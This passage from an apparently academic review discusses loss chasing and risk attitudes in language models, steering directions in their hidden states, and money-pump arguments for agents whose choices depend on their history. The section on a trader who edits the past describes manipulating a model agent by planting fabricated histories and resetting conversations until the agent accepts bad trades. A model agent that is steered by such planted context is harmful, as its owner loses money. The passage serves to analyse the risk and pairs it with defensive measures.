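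Matching people on a single measure can also be a coincidence. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a task with 90 choices between a sure amount and an even-odds gamble. They compared the results with data from 747 people. GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people, while the older models gambled at different rates.

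But GPT-4.1's rate was also close to the 55% of an agent that maximises expected value, so the newer models may have been approaching that agent rather than people. The average weight on losses relative to gains fell from 2.72 in GPT-3.5 to 0.57 in GPT-4.1, which is below both people's weight and the weight of 1 that maximises expected value. People's loss aversion was similar to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the two models in between. An agent with a weight of 2.72 refuses an even chance of winning 40 points or losing 20, while one with a weight of 0.57 accepts an even chance of winning 40 or losing 54, a bet that loses 7 points on average.

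Wang and colleagues suggest that later training rewarded answers that seemed mathematically helpful. This is a conjecture, since the model versions differ in many other ways, and a reward for good arithmetic would not explain a weight far below 1. They also asked the models to rate their happiness during the task and found that past results influenced the ratings for longer in newer versions, but they did not test whether a low rating led to a different bet.

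Another study found that models' reported feelings about gains and losses differ from people's and depend on how the question is asked. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how they would feel about winning or losing various sums. When the models rated each sum separately, eight of nine rated gains more intensely overall than equal losses, while people in a similar experiment rated the two about equally. When two of the models rated all the sums together, the difference disappeared in one and reversed in the other. The difference also largely disappeared when models chose between a sure amount and a gamble, so how a model says a loss would feel is poor evidence of how it will bet.

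### What pretraining leaves and later training changes

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether cognitive biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions. Biases should be similar among models that share the same pretraining if pretraining causes them, or among models fine-tuned on the same instructions if the instructions do.

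They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and measured 32 biases in each resulting model. They grouped the models in different ways and scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores for tighter, more separate groups. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instructions and 0.014 for random groups. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

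So pretraining mattered more than the choice of instructions, but 0.104 still indicates a loose grouping. Fine-tuning also greatly changed how strongly some biases appeared. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability distorts judgements of logic, T5's score rose from about zero to 0.50 after its original fine-tuning, while OLMo's fell from about zero to −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues interpret this as fine-tuning bringing out a hidden bias whose direction pretraining had already set.

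Biases that originate in pretraining would fit the imitation view, but the experiment can't establish that they came from human text. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, and either difference could have shaped their biases. In a preliminary result from Marks and Vollberg, Llama 3.1 405B with no fine-tuning rated a £5 gain at 41 and a £5 loss at −32 on a scale from −50 to 50. Pretraining on human text apparently led it to rate gains more intensely than losses, a pattern that people in the comparable experiment did not show.

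Other kinds of training can change behaviour more than the instructions in Itzhak and colleagues' study did. Ge and colleagues compared ordinary and reasoning versions of open models from the same families. When the prompt stated the odds, the reasoning versions consistently behaved more like a payoff maximiser. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct belonged to the conversational group, while its mathematical counterpart belonged to the reasoning group. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning probably separates the groups.

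Reasoning models also work through a problem before answering, so the benefit might come from that extra reasoning. Asking conversational models for a mathematical explanation did not reproduce the benefit, and often made their choices less rational than asking for a one-sentence explanation did. So the training seems to matter, but the comparison doesn't show whether it removed a bias or taught the models a calculation that usually prevents the bias from determining the answer. Fine-tuning towards a chosen level of risk aversion, as Buchanan and Foster did with portfolios, similarly shows that a tendency can be adjusted, but not where it came from.

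### Signs of risk inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Lee and colleagues examined the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B just before each decision in three games: the slot machine, the investment game and a roulette-style wheel. They tested whether these numbers could help predict how riskily the model was about to bet, beyond what its balance and the round number predicted.

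On the slot machine, the hidden states explained about 17% of the remaining variation in the share of its balance that Gemma bet, and 11% for Llama. They explained 6% of the variation in how much that share rose after a loss for Gemma, and 11% for Llama. This signal might help someone monitor an agent, but it is too weak to predict a single bet reliably.

The signals also differed between games. In the slot machine and the investment game, the share of the balance bet was easiest to predict, while on the wheel it was the increase in betting after a loss. Whenever Lee and colleagues applied a prediction formula from one game to another, it did worse than guessing the average. They found a weak pattern common to the games that helped separate bankruptcies from voluntary stops, but in Gemma it overlapped with information about the balance. These results look more like several game-specific signals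 than one general appetite for risk.

A signal can predict a bet without influencing it. To look for a signal that influences bets, Lee and colleagues compared a model's hidden states in rounds where it bet unusually boldly for its balance and round number with those in rounds where it bet unusually cautiously. The average difference gave them a direction, a fixed pattern of change that they could add to the model's hidden state or remove from it.

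Adding this direction raised both models' bets, and adding more of it raised them further. Removing it lowered the average bet, as a share of the balance, by 3.7 percentage points in Gemma and 5.2 in Llama. Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects, as did the direction that had been useful for predicting bets, so the best predictor of risky betting is not necessarily what causes it. Lee and colleagues chose the six layers in which the bold-betting direction worked best, which may exaggerate its effect.

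On Gemma, they also tried directions taken from one game in the other games. Seven of ten combinations changed behaviour as predicted, one short of the pass mark they had set beforehand. All three failures were on the wheel, where Gemma already chose to spin in 82% of rounds and so had little room to spin more. These transfers are the most direct evidence for a disposition, because a direction taken from one game partly controls behaviour in others.

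But the direction corresponds to bold betting in general, and a model that bets boldly after both wins and losses is not chasing its losses. An experiment could give the model two transcripts with the same balance and known odds, one with a run of losses and one without. If the losses moved the hidden state along this direction, and removing the direction made the bets equal, the experiment would have identified one way that past losses affect the model's bets.

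Even that would not show where the tendency came from, because a model that imitates a reckless gambler must also have something in its hidden states that makes its bets large. The direction might be part of a general tendency to take risks, or part of how the model imitates the gambler.

### How both views can be true

A model can learn a bias by imitating people and still have it as a disposition, meaning that the bias appears widely and reliably. Someone who learned to gamble by copying a parent still has a gambling habit. Similarly, a model may have learned to chase losses from stories about people and now do so in every task it receives.

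A simple formula shows how the two fit together. Let c be a character or kind of writer that the model might imitate, and let h be the transcript. The probability of action a is then

P(a | h) = Σ P(c | h) × P(a | h, c)

Suppose a model imitates one of two characters in each run: a gambler, who bets again after a loss 90% of the time, or an accountant, who does so 10% of the time. If a casino prompt makes the model imitate the gambler in 60% of runs, it bets again in 58% of runs. If a budget prompt reduces the gambler's share to 10%, the model bets again in 18%. Here, the prompt determines how often the model imitates each character. Now suppose further training makes the model imitate the accountant in 95% of runs, whatever the prompt. It then bets again in 14% of runs. Its caution is now a stable disposition, although every choice still imitates one of the two characters.

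The formula is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that models contain a list of characters. Still, it makes clear why a bias matters even if it comes from imitation. If an agent with access to a company's account imitates a gambler, the company can lose money. The practical question is how far the bias extends beyond the setting where researchers found it.

So far, the setting appears to matter a great deal. Payne's models took more risks when losing a match but fewer when losing a career. In Lee and colleagues' slot-machine games with free stakes, the average bankruptcy rate across four models rose from 11.5% with none of the five prompt additions to 59% with all five. Some tendencies, such as position bias, carry over between tasks, but those are not especially humanlike.

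But most of these experiments measure attitudes to risk or to the wording of losses, not reactions to an agent's own past. A direct test would present the same past losses, current balance and odds as a casino story, a purchasing task and a bare list of numbers, each under several personas, and compare each version with one that has no past losses. If the losses changed the agent's choice by a similar amount in every version, a developer could expect the same problem in new tasks. Rewriting the prompt might be enough to fix the problem if the losses mattered only in the casino story.

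## Whether money-pump arguments apply to agents with history-dependent choices

A bias can cost an agent money without exposing it to a money pump, which is a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off whatever happens. An agent that bets again after every loss may lose a lot, but it may also get lucky. Whether a trader can build a money pump against an agent depends on why the agent's history changes its choices.

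### Four explanations of the same behaviour

If an agent takes a bet after some histories and declines the same bet after others, there are at least four possible explanations, and each affects the money-pump argument differently.

| Why the history changes the choice | Premise that fails | Does a pump work? |
|---|---|---|
| The history is evidence about the options | None | No |
| A plan, or a risk already run, still counts | Separability | Not while the agent has a record of the plan or the risk |
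| The reference point shifts as the agent wins or loses | Dynamic consistency, as well as separability | Yes |
| The agent chooses at random or copies earlier turns | That choices express a preference | The agent can lose money, but this does not show a flaw in its preferences |

Learning does not violate separability, which applies only to choices made with the same information. An agent that learns may pay to enter a series of bets on a coin, lose four times, and pay again to leave. The two payments are the cost of learning about the coin rather than a certain loss, because the agent would have stayed if the early tosses had gone well.

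Resolute choosers and agents that follow Machina's rule violate separability, but they carry out their plans, so a trader cannot get them to pay for a change and then pay again to undo it.

An agent can also lose money because its answers are noisy. If it answers at random when a trader offers to swap two identical tickets for 10 cents, it loses an average of 5 cents per offer. An agent that copies its earlier answers can lose more. With the repetition bonus described earlier, an agent that has just said yes says yes again 73% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equally attractive, so a trader could start with a few free swaps and then begin to charge. A developer would want to fix both problems, but neither shows that the agent's preferences are at fault, as a money pump is meant to, because the agent has no preference between the tickets.

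### A pump that uses a shifting reference point

An agent with $100 holds a contract on a fair coin. If it wins the first toss, it receives $10 and the contract ends. If it loses, it pays $10 and has to toss again to win or lose another $10. Before the first toss, a trader offers to remove the second toss for 10 cents. After a loss, the trader will offer to restore it for another 10 cents. The agent knows about both offers from the start.

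Before playing, the agent judges outcomes by its total money, valuing x dollars at √x. The original contract leaves it with $110 half the time, and with $100 or $80 a quarter of the time each, which gives an expected utility of 9.980. Paying to remove the second toss leaves it with $109.90 or $89.90 with equal probability, which gives a higher expected utility of 9.982, so it pays.

If it then loses, it has $89.90 and now measures losses from $100, valuing a loss of x at −2√x. Stopping leaves it down $10.10, which it values at −6.4. Paying to toss again leaves it down either 20 cents or $20.20, with an average value of −4.9, so it pays again.

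| Tosses | Result with no trades | Result for this agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +$10.00 | +$9.90 | −$0.10 |
| Lose, then win | $0.00 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Lose, then lose | −$20.00 | −$20.20 | −$0.20 |

The agent is worse off in every row. It changes its mind like the gamblers in Heimer and colleagues' experiment, who planned to quit early if they were losing but then kept playing.

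Loss chasing alone would not be enough for this pump. If the agent had measured gains and losses from $100 all along, it would have valued the contract at −0.7 with the second toss and −1.6 without it, so it would have refused to pay to remove the toss. It would still have tossed again after a loss, but it would have planned to do so. Such an agent maximises expected utility, because it ranks every gamble by the average of a fixed function of its final balance, so there is no change of mind for the pump to exploit. Finding that a model bets more after losses therefore doesn't show that it is exploitable, unless the experiment also shows that the model preferred beforehand to do something else.

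Paying to reverse a choice isn't always irrational, because tastes can change. Someone might move to the coast, come to prefer the city, and move back, paying for both moves. Gustafsson holds preferences fixed throughout his money pumps for this reason. But a change in tastes does not so easily excuse the agent with the contract, which always prefers more money to less and can predict its change of mind.

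Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, call this kind of change an anticipated preference reversal. An agent faces one if it prefers X to Y now but knows that it will like Y at least as much as X whether or not some event occurs. In the example, X is the contract without the second toss and Y is the contract with it. After a loss, the agent prefers Y. After a win, the two contracts pay the same, so it likes them equally. Elga and Gustafsson argue that any agent with such a reversal is open to a money pump.

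They use the idea against people who prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. Their proof assumes that the agent's preferences over final outcomes stay the same, and that possibilities it has ruled out no longer affect its choices. An agent that follows Machina's rule violates the second assumption, because risks that did not come true still affect its choices.

### Resolve, foresight and forgetting

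A resolute agent pays 10 cents to remove the second toss, refuses to restore it, and finishes either $9.90 ahead or $10.10 behind. It is not certain to end up worse off than if it had refused both trades, because it has avoided the chance of losing $20.

An agent with foresight predicts that it would pay to restore the second toss, so it refuses to pay to remove it. It loses no fees but keeps a contract that it likes less. The trader can exploit this foresight by starting with a contract that has no second toss. The trader will offer a free second toss after a loss unless the agent first pays 10 cents. The agent does not want to take the second toss but knows that it would, so it pays. It ends up gaining $9.90 or losing $10.10, although it could have gained or lost $10 by declining both offers.

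A fresh context also stops the original pump. Suppose the program makes a new call after the loss and shows the model only its balance of $89.90 and the offer. The text doesn't mention $100, so the agent values its total money as it did at the start. Stopping has a utility of 9.48 and paying for another toss has an expected utility of 9.46, so the agent stops, as it had planned, even though the plan is no longer in its context.

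The same reset does harm in the common-ratio pump. After the spade appears, a fresh call is given only the choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and the agent pays $10 for the sure money. A record of its plan could have prevented this. Deleting the transcript therefore makes an agent easier to exploit if it needs its history to keep to a plan, even though it protects an agent whose history would lead it to abandon one.

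### Who is the agent?

Money-pump arguments assume that one agent makes all the choices and bears the result. This is usually obvious for a person, but with a language model, the agent could be the weights, a single conversation, or the whole system with its memory and accounts.

Whether anyone has lost money can depend on whether two conversations running on the same weights count as one agent. In the earlier example from Dillenberger and Rozen's model, an agent valued the same ticket at $35 after a disappointment and $45 after a pleasant surprise. Suppose each conversation has one of these histories. A trader buys the ticket for $36 from the conversation with the disappointment and sells it to the other for $44. Each conversation gets a better price than its own valuation, but together they have the same ticket and $8 less than before.

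If the model acts for a different customer in each conversation, the trades are ordinary exchanges between parties that value the ticket differently. If it acts for the same company in both, the company is certain to end up with its original ticket and $8 less. The model's weights are the same in either case, but they own nothing and store no record of the trades.

Researchers who want to predict a model's behaviour in new conversations need to study its weights, which determine how it responds to each possible transcript. A single conversation fits the classical money-pump argument well if it contains every offer and every result. For questions about money, however, the most useful unit to analyse is the system whose account pays the fees, which may include many conversations, a file of notes and ordinary software.

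The company could stop the trader without changing how the model treats risk in either conversation. It could keep a shared ledger of recent sales and add a rule against buying back a ticket for more than the ticket just sold for.

### A trader who can edit the past

In Gustafsson's pumps, the agent moves through a series of offers in one direction. It knows all the offers in advance, and the trader knows nothing about them that the agent doesn't. A trader who controls what a language model reads can violate each of these conditions.

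An exploiter can reset the conversation until the agent accepts a bad offer. If the agent accepts in 10% of runs, the chance that it accepts at least once in 20 attempts is about 88%. People can also face the same offer repeatedly, but they remember having refused it. A model that starts afresh each time cannot tell that it has seen the offer before.

A trader can also choose the history the agent sees. If one owner's agent values the ticket at $35 after bad news and $45 after good news, the trader can plant the bad news, buy the ticket, delete the conversation, plant the good news and sell the ticket back. The trader can repeat this until the account runs out of money, because the agent never sees the earlier rounds.

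Even an agent with perfect preferences can lose this way. Take the agent that thought its coin was equally likely to be fair or to win only one time in four, and suppose it values gambles at their average payoff. A ticket that pays $100 if the next toss wins is worth $29 to this agent after four losses and $49 after four wins. A trader who plants four losses can buy the ticket from the agent for $30, then plant four wins and sell it back for $48. The agent loses $18 even though it uses Bayes' rule correctly.

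A loss to a trader who invents the history does not show that an agent's preferences are inconsistent, because the agent may simply have been deceived. Gustafsson excludes such cases by requiring that the trader know no more than the agent.

A fairer experiment would tell the agent that the trader wrote the history and that the history has no connection with the coin. A learning agent should then value the ticket at $37.50 whichever history it reads. If the agent still sold after invented losses and bought after invented wins, the history would be affecting its choices in some way other than as evidence.

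The loss matters more to a developer than the distinction does. The practical defence is to keep the record of trades where other parties cannot change it and have software check the balance and past results before the agent trades.

### Do money pumps assume an agent without memory?

A common objection to Gustafsson's argument is that separability describes an agent with no memory. Someone with cyclic preferences could see from the whole series of offers that the last trade would leave them with a worse version of what they started with, and refuse it. They would be going against their preference at that moment, but they would keep their money.

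Separability restricts how agents use their memory, but it does not require them to forget. Gustafsson's agents know the whole decision tree and may remember every trade. They can treat an earlier result as evidence, but an opportunity they have already lost cannot make an option better or worse. The dispute is therefore about whether a lost opportunity can be a reason to choose one option over another.

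Defenders of money-pump arguments also say that the arguments concern agents that want certain outcomes. An agent that enjoys trading in circles values the trades themselves, so the fees may be worth paying. Critics reply that an agent can also care about how a whole series of events unfolds and still be pursuing a goal. If the critics are right, money-pump arguments apply only to agents that care about nothing but the final outcome, and it remains an open question whether a language model is such an agent.

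The objection does not apply to a model that starts each decision in a fresh context. Its context contains only the current decision, so earlier choices cannot affect it and its choices satisfy separability. Money pumps that assume separability therefore apply more directly to this model than to people.

### The 2026 case for dropping independence

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay from 2026, argues that rational agents need not satisfy independence. It starts from Hammond's theorem, which derives independence from separability and dynamic consistency. The original money pump works only if the agent departs from its plan, so a dynamically consistent agent avoids it. An agent can therefore give up separability and violate independence without losing money to this pump, as long as it stays dynamically consistent.

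A 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant supports the essay. Garrabrant wrote that arguments for expected utility assume an agent stops caring about possibilities its observations have ruled out. An "updateless" agent still cares about them. It chooses a single policy that covers every possible observation and judges that policy as a whole, much as a resolute chooser judges a plan.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the essay was wrong to describe sophisticated choosers, who use foresight, as immune to money pumps. They can end up paying for something they could have kept for free, which is the usual definition of being pumped. The essay now includes a correction and treats only resolute choice as safe.

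Thornley also raised Gustafsson's dilemma, that a resolute agent must either act against its preferences or change them. The essay answers with ergodicity economics, an approach developed by Ole Peters and others in which an agent maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. The essay argues that this agent wants the same thing at every decision point, so it never has to act against its preferences or change them.

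Other commenters objected that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser also keeps to its plans, so keeping to a plan does not show that an agent violates independence. They also argued that when gains and losses multiply wealth, an agent that maximises growth, such as a gambler who follows the Kelly criterion, maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which satisfies independence.

The author replies that the growth rule changes with the type of gamble. It uses logarithms when results multiply wealth and plain sums when they add to it. If two gambles share a branch, and changing that branch changes which rule applies to the whole gamble, the agent may reverse its preference between the two, which the independence axiom forbids.

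This reply doesn't solve the original problem. Once chance has ruled out the shared branch, the agent could work out again which rule fits what remains. It may then want to abandon its plan, and a trader can exploit the change. An agent that doesn't reconsider the rule is being resolute, and it still needs a reason for that. The essay is right that an agent can avoid money pumps without satisfying independence, but it is less successful in explaining why an agent should care about a plan once the circumstances that justified it have gone.

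A developer may not need that explanation, because software can enforce a plan by refusing any bet beyond a limit that the agent set earlier. Gustafsson's reply that a trader could make binding oneself to a plan expensive is weak here, because in most real systems the trader does not control what the developer pays to enforce the limit.

### Refusing anything worse than what was declined

An agent can also use its past only to break ties. Thornley (2023) proposes this in *There are no coherence theorems* for agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent has no preference between some options A and B, and adding a small bonus to A does not create one.

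The company in the earlier example can lose $10,000 by swapping project A and a grant for project B, then swapping B for A without the grant. Thornley's rule forbids an agent from choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. The company has given up A with the grant, so it may not take A without it. Keeping B doesn't conflict with the company's preferences, because it has no preference between B and A alone.

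The company's choice is history-dependent, since it might have accepted A without the grant if it had owned B from the start. To an observer, this could look like a sunk-cost effect.

Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against a preference if the agent has transitive preferences, knows which offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can take A now, or wait and choose between B and C. It waits only if at least one of B and C is not worse than A. The rule could later force it to act against a preference only if it preferred B to C but had to choose C because B was worse than A. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have waited.

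*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) extends the result to decisions involving chance. At each point, the agent considers the plans it finds acceptable and discards any that was worse than another at an earlier point. Petersen proves that this prevents sure losses for agents with foresight. For naive agents, the proof also requires that an event's probability not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Foresight alone was not enough, so the agent must also take into account how its plans compared earlier.

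A reply to Petersen objects that the agent effectively completes its preferences at the start, because from then on it acts as if it could rank everything. The original article had already discussed a similar worry with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water.

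Gustafsson considers a similar policy of keeping to a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. He argues that departing would not be irrational either, because the reason for the original choice no longer applies. This does not refute Thornley, who asks whether capable agents would follow such a rule, not whether rationality requires it. An agent that can avoid losses without giving anything up has a good motive to do so.

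To follow the rule, an agent only needs a list of the options it has declined, and software could check each new offer against that list. If the agent's history were kept in a sliding window that deletes old turns, it would lose the rule's protection without warning. Surprise offers are harder to handle because every option now available may be worse than something the agent turned down, in which case the rule would forbid every choice.

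The rule also doesn't help the agent with the coin contract. After a loss, the agent considers stopping worse than the original contract it gave up, and paying for another toss worse too, so the rule permits neither. Thornley's proof doesn't apply here because it assumes stable preferences, and this agent's preferences have changed.

### A test that separates the explanations

Experiments on people provide a model. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, split the usual theory into four principles and tested them with real money. They found violations of "timing independence", roughly the principle that it should not matter whether people decide before or after a chance event. Testing the principles separately shows which one fails, whereas the common-ratio pattern alone shows only that at least one does.

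In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, a Nottingham discussion paper, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) compared a plan, a later choice and a choice with no history. In their experiment, 157 people in Rotterdam picked a colour and could win €10 if a card of that colour was drawn. For the choice with no history, a bag held 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. A second bag held twice as many cards, all numbered, with the same mix of colours among odd and even numbers. For the plan, people chose a colour in case the winning card was odd and a colour in case it was even. They then learned which it was and chose again.

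Someone who dislikes unknown odds can plan to bet on blue if the card is odd and yellow if it is even. This plan wins with 67 of the 200 cards, whatever the mix of blue and yellow, while betting on red in both cases wins with 66. But once they learn that the card is odd, blue is a bet with unknown odds, and red becomes tempting.

Comparing the plan with the later choice tests dynamic consistency, while comparing the later choice with the one that had no history tests separability. Among the 51 people who disliked unknown odds, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated separability. Of the 22 who had made the safer blue-and-yellow plan, 17 switched to red when they learned whether the card was odd or even.

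This experiment could not distinguish naive choosers from sophisticated or resolute ones, because the participants did not know they would choose twice. The choice with no history also used a different bag, which a different person had filled. An experiment on a model could avoid both problems by announcing the second choice in advance in some runs and using the same final gamble in all of them.

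Researchers could use the coin contract without its fees. First, they would ask the model whether it would want an optional second toss after a loss. In some runs they would leave this plan in the transcript, and in others they would ask for it in a separate call, because the model might copy a plan it can see. Next, they would toss a real coin. If the model lost, they would offer it a choice between keeping its $90 and tossing again for $10.

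They would also offer the same choice in two other versions. One would have a neutral history of the same length and format, in which the coin toss decides something trivial and the balance is $90 throughout. The other would have no history. Every version would state that the coin is fair, to rule out learning as an explanation. They would also vary the wording and the order of the options in each version.

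| Plan | After a real loss | After a neutral history | With no history | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Toss | Stop | Stop | The reference point shifted |
| Toss | Toss | Stop | Stop | The plan, or a fixed reference point, still counts |
| Stop | Toss | Toss | Stop | The model copies earlier turns or reacts to any transcript |
| Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | The history has no clear effect |

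The entries describe what the model does most often, since few models will choose the same way in every run. Researchers could test whether a plan or a fixed reference point explains the second row by removing the plan from the transcript and seeing whether the model still tosses again.

They would add the trader and the two fees only after that. An agent with a shifting reference point should pay both fees whenever it loses the first toss, which happens in half of all runs. An agent that accepts or rejects each offer at random would pay both in 12.5% of runs.

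People who face several versions of a problem may remember their earlier answers. *When Allais meets Ulysses* describes an experiment that gave the same people every version. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, instead tested separability by comparing different groups. Researchers can test a language model on every version in separate contexts, using the same weights, so its answers to one version cannot influence its answers to the next.

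Researchers have run several parts of this test on language models. Xiao and Yu compared relevant, neutral and empty histories, but they supplied the history themselves, it contained some evidence, and the agents had made no plan. Kumaran and colleagues kept the question fixed and showed or hid the model's earlier answer, which involved no gains or losses. Lee and colleagues recorded changing targets but not firm plans to stop, and the balance changed along with the history. Rong and colleagues reduced the balance without adding any losses, but had no matching games in which a player had lost the chips.

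None of these studies asked a model for a plan and then offered it the same remaining options with a real, a neutral and an empty history. None charged a model to change its plan and then charged it again to change back. Some models clearly respond to their past in ways that evidence does not justify, but it is still unknown whether a money pump could exploit those responses.
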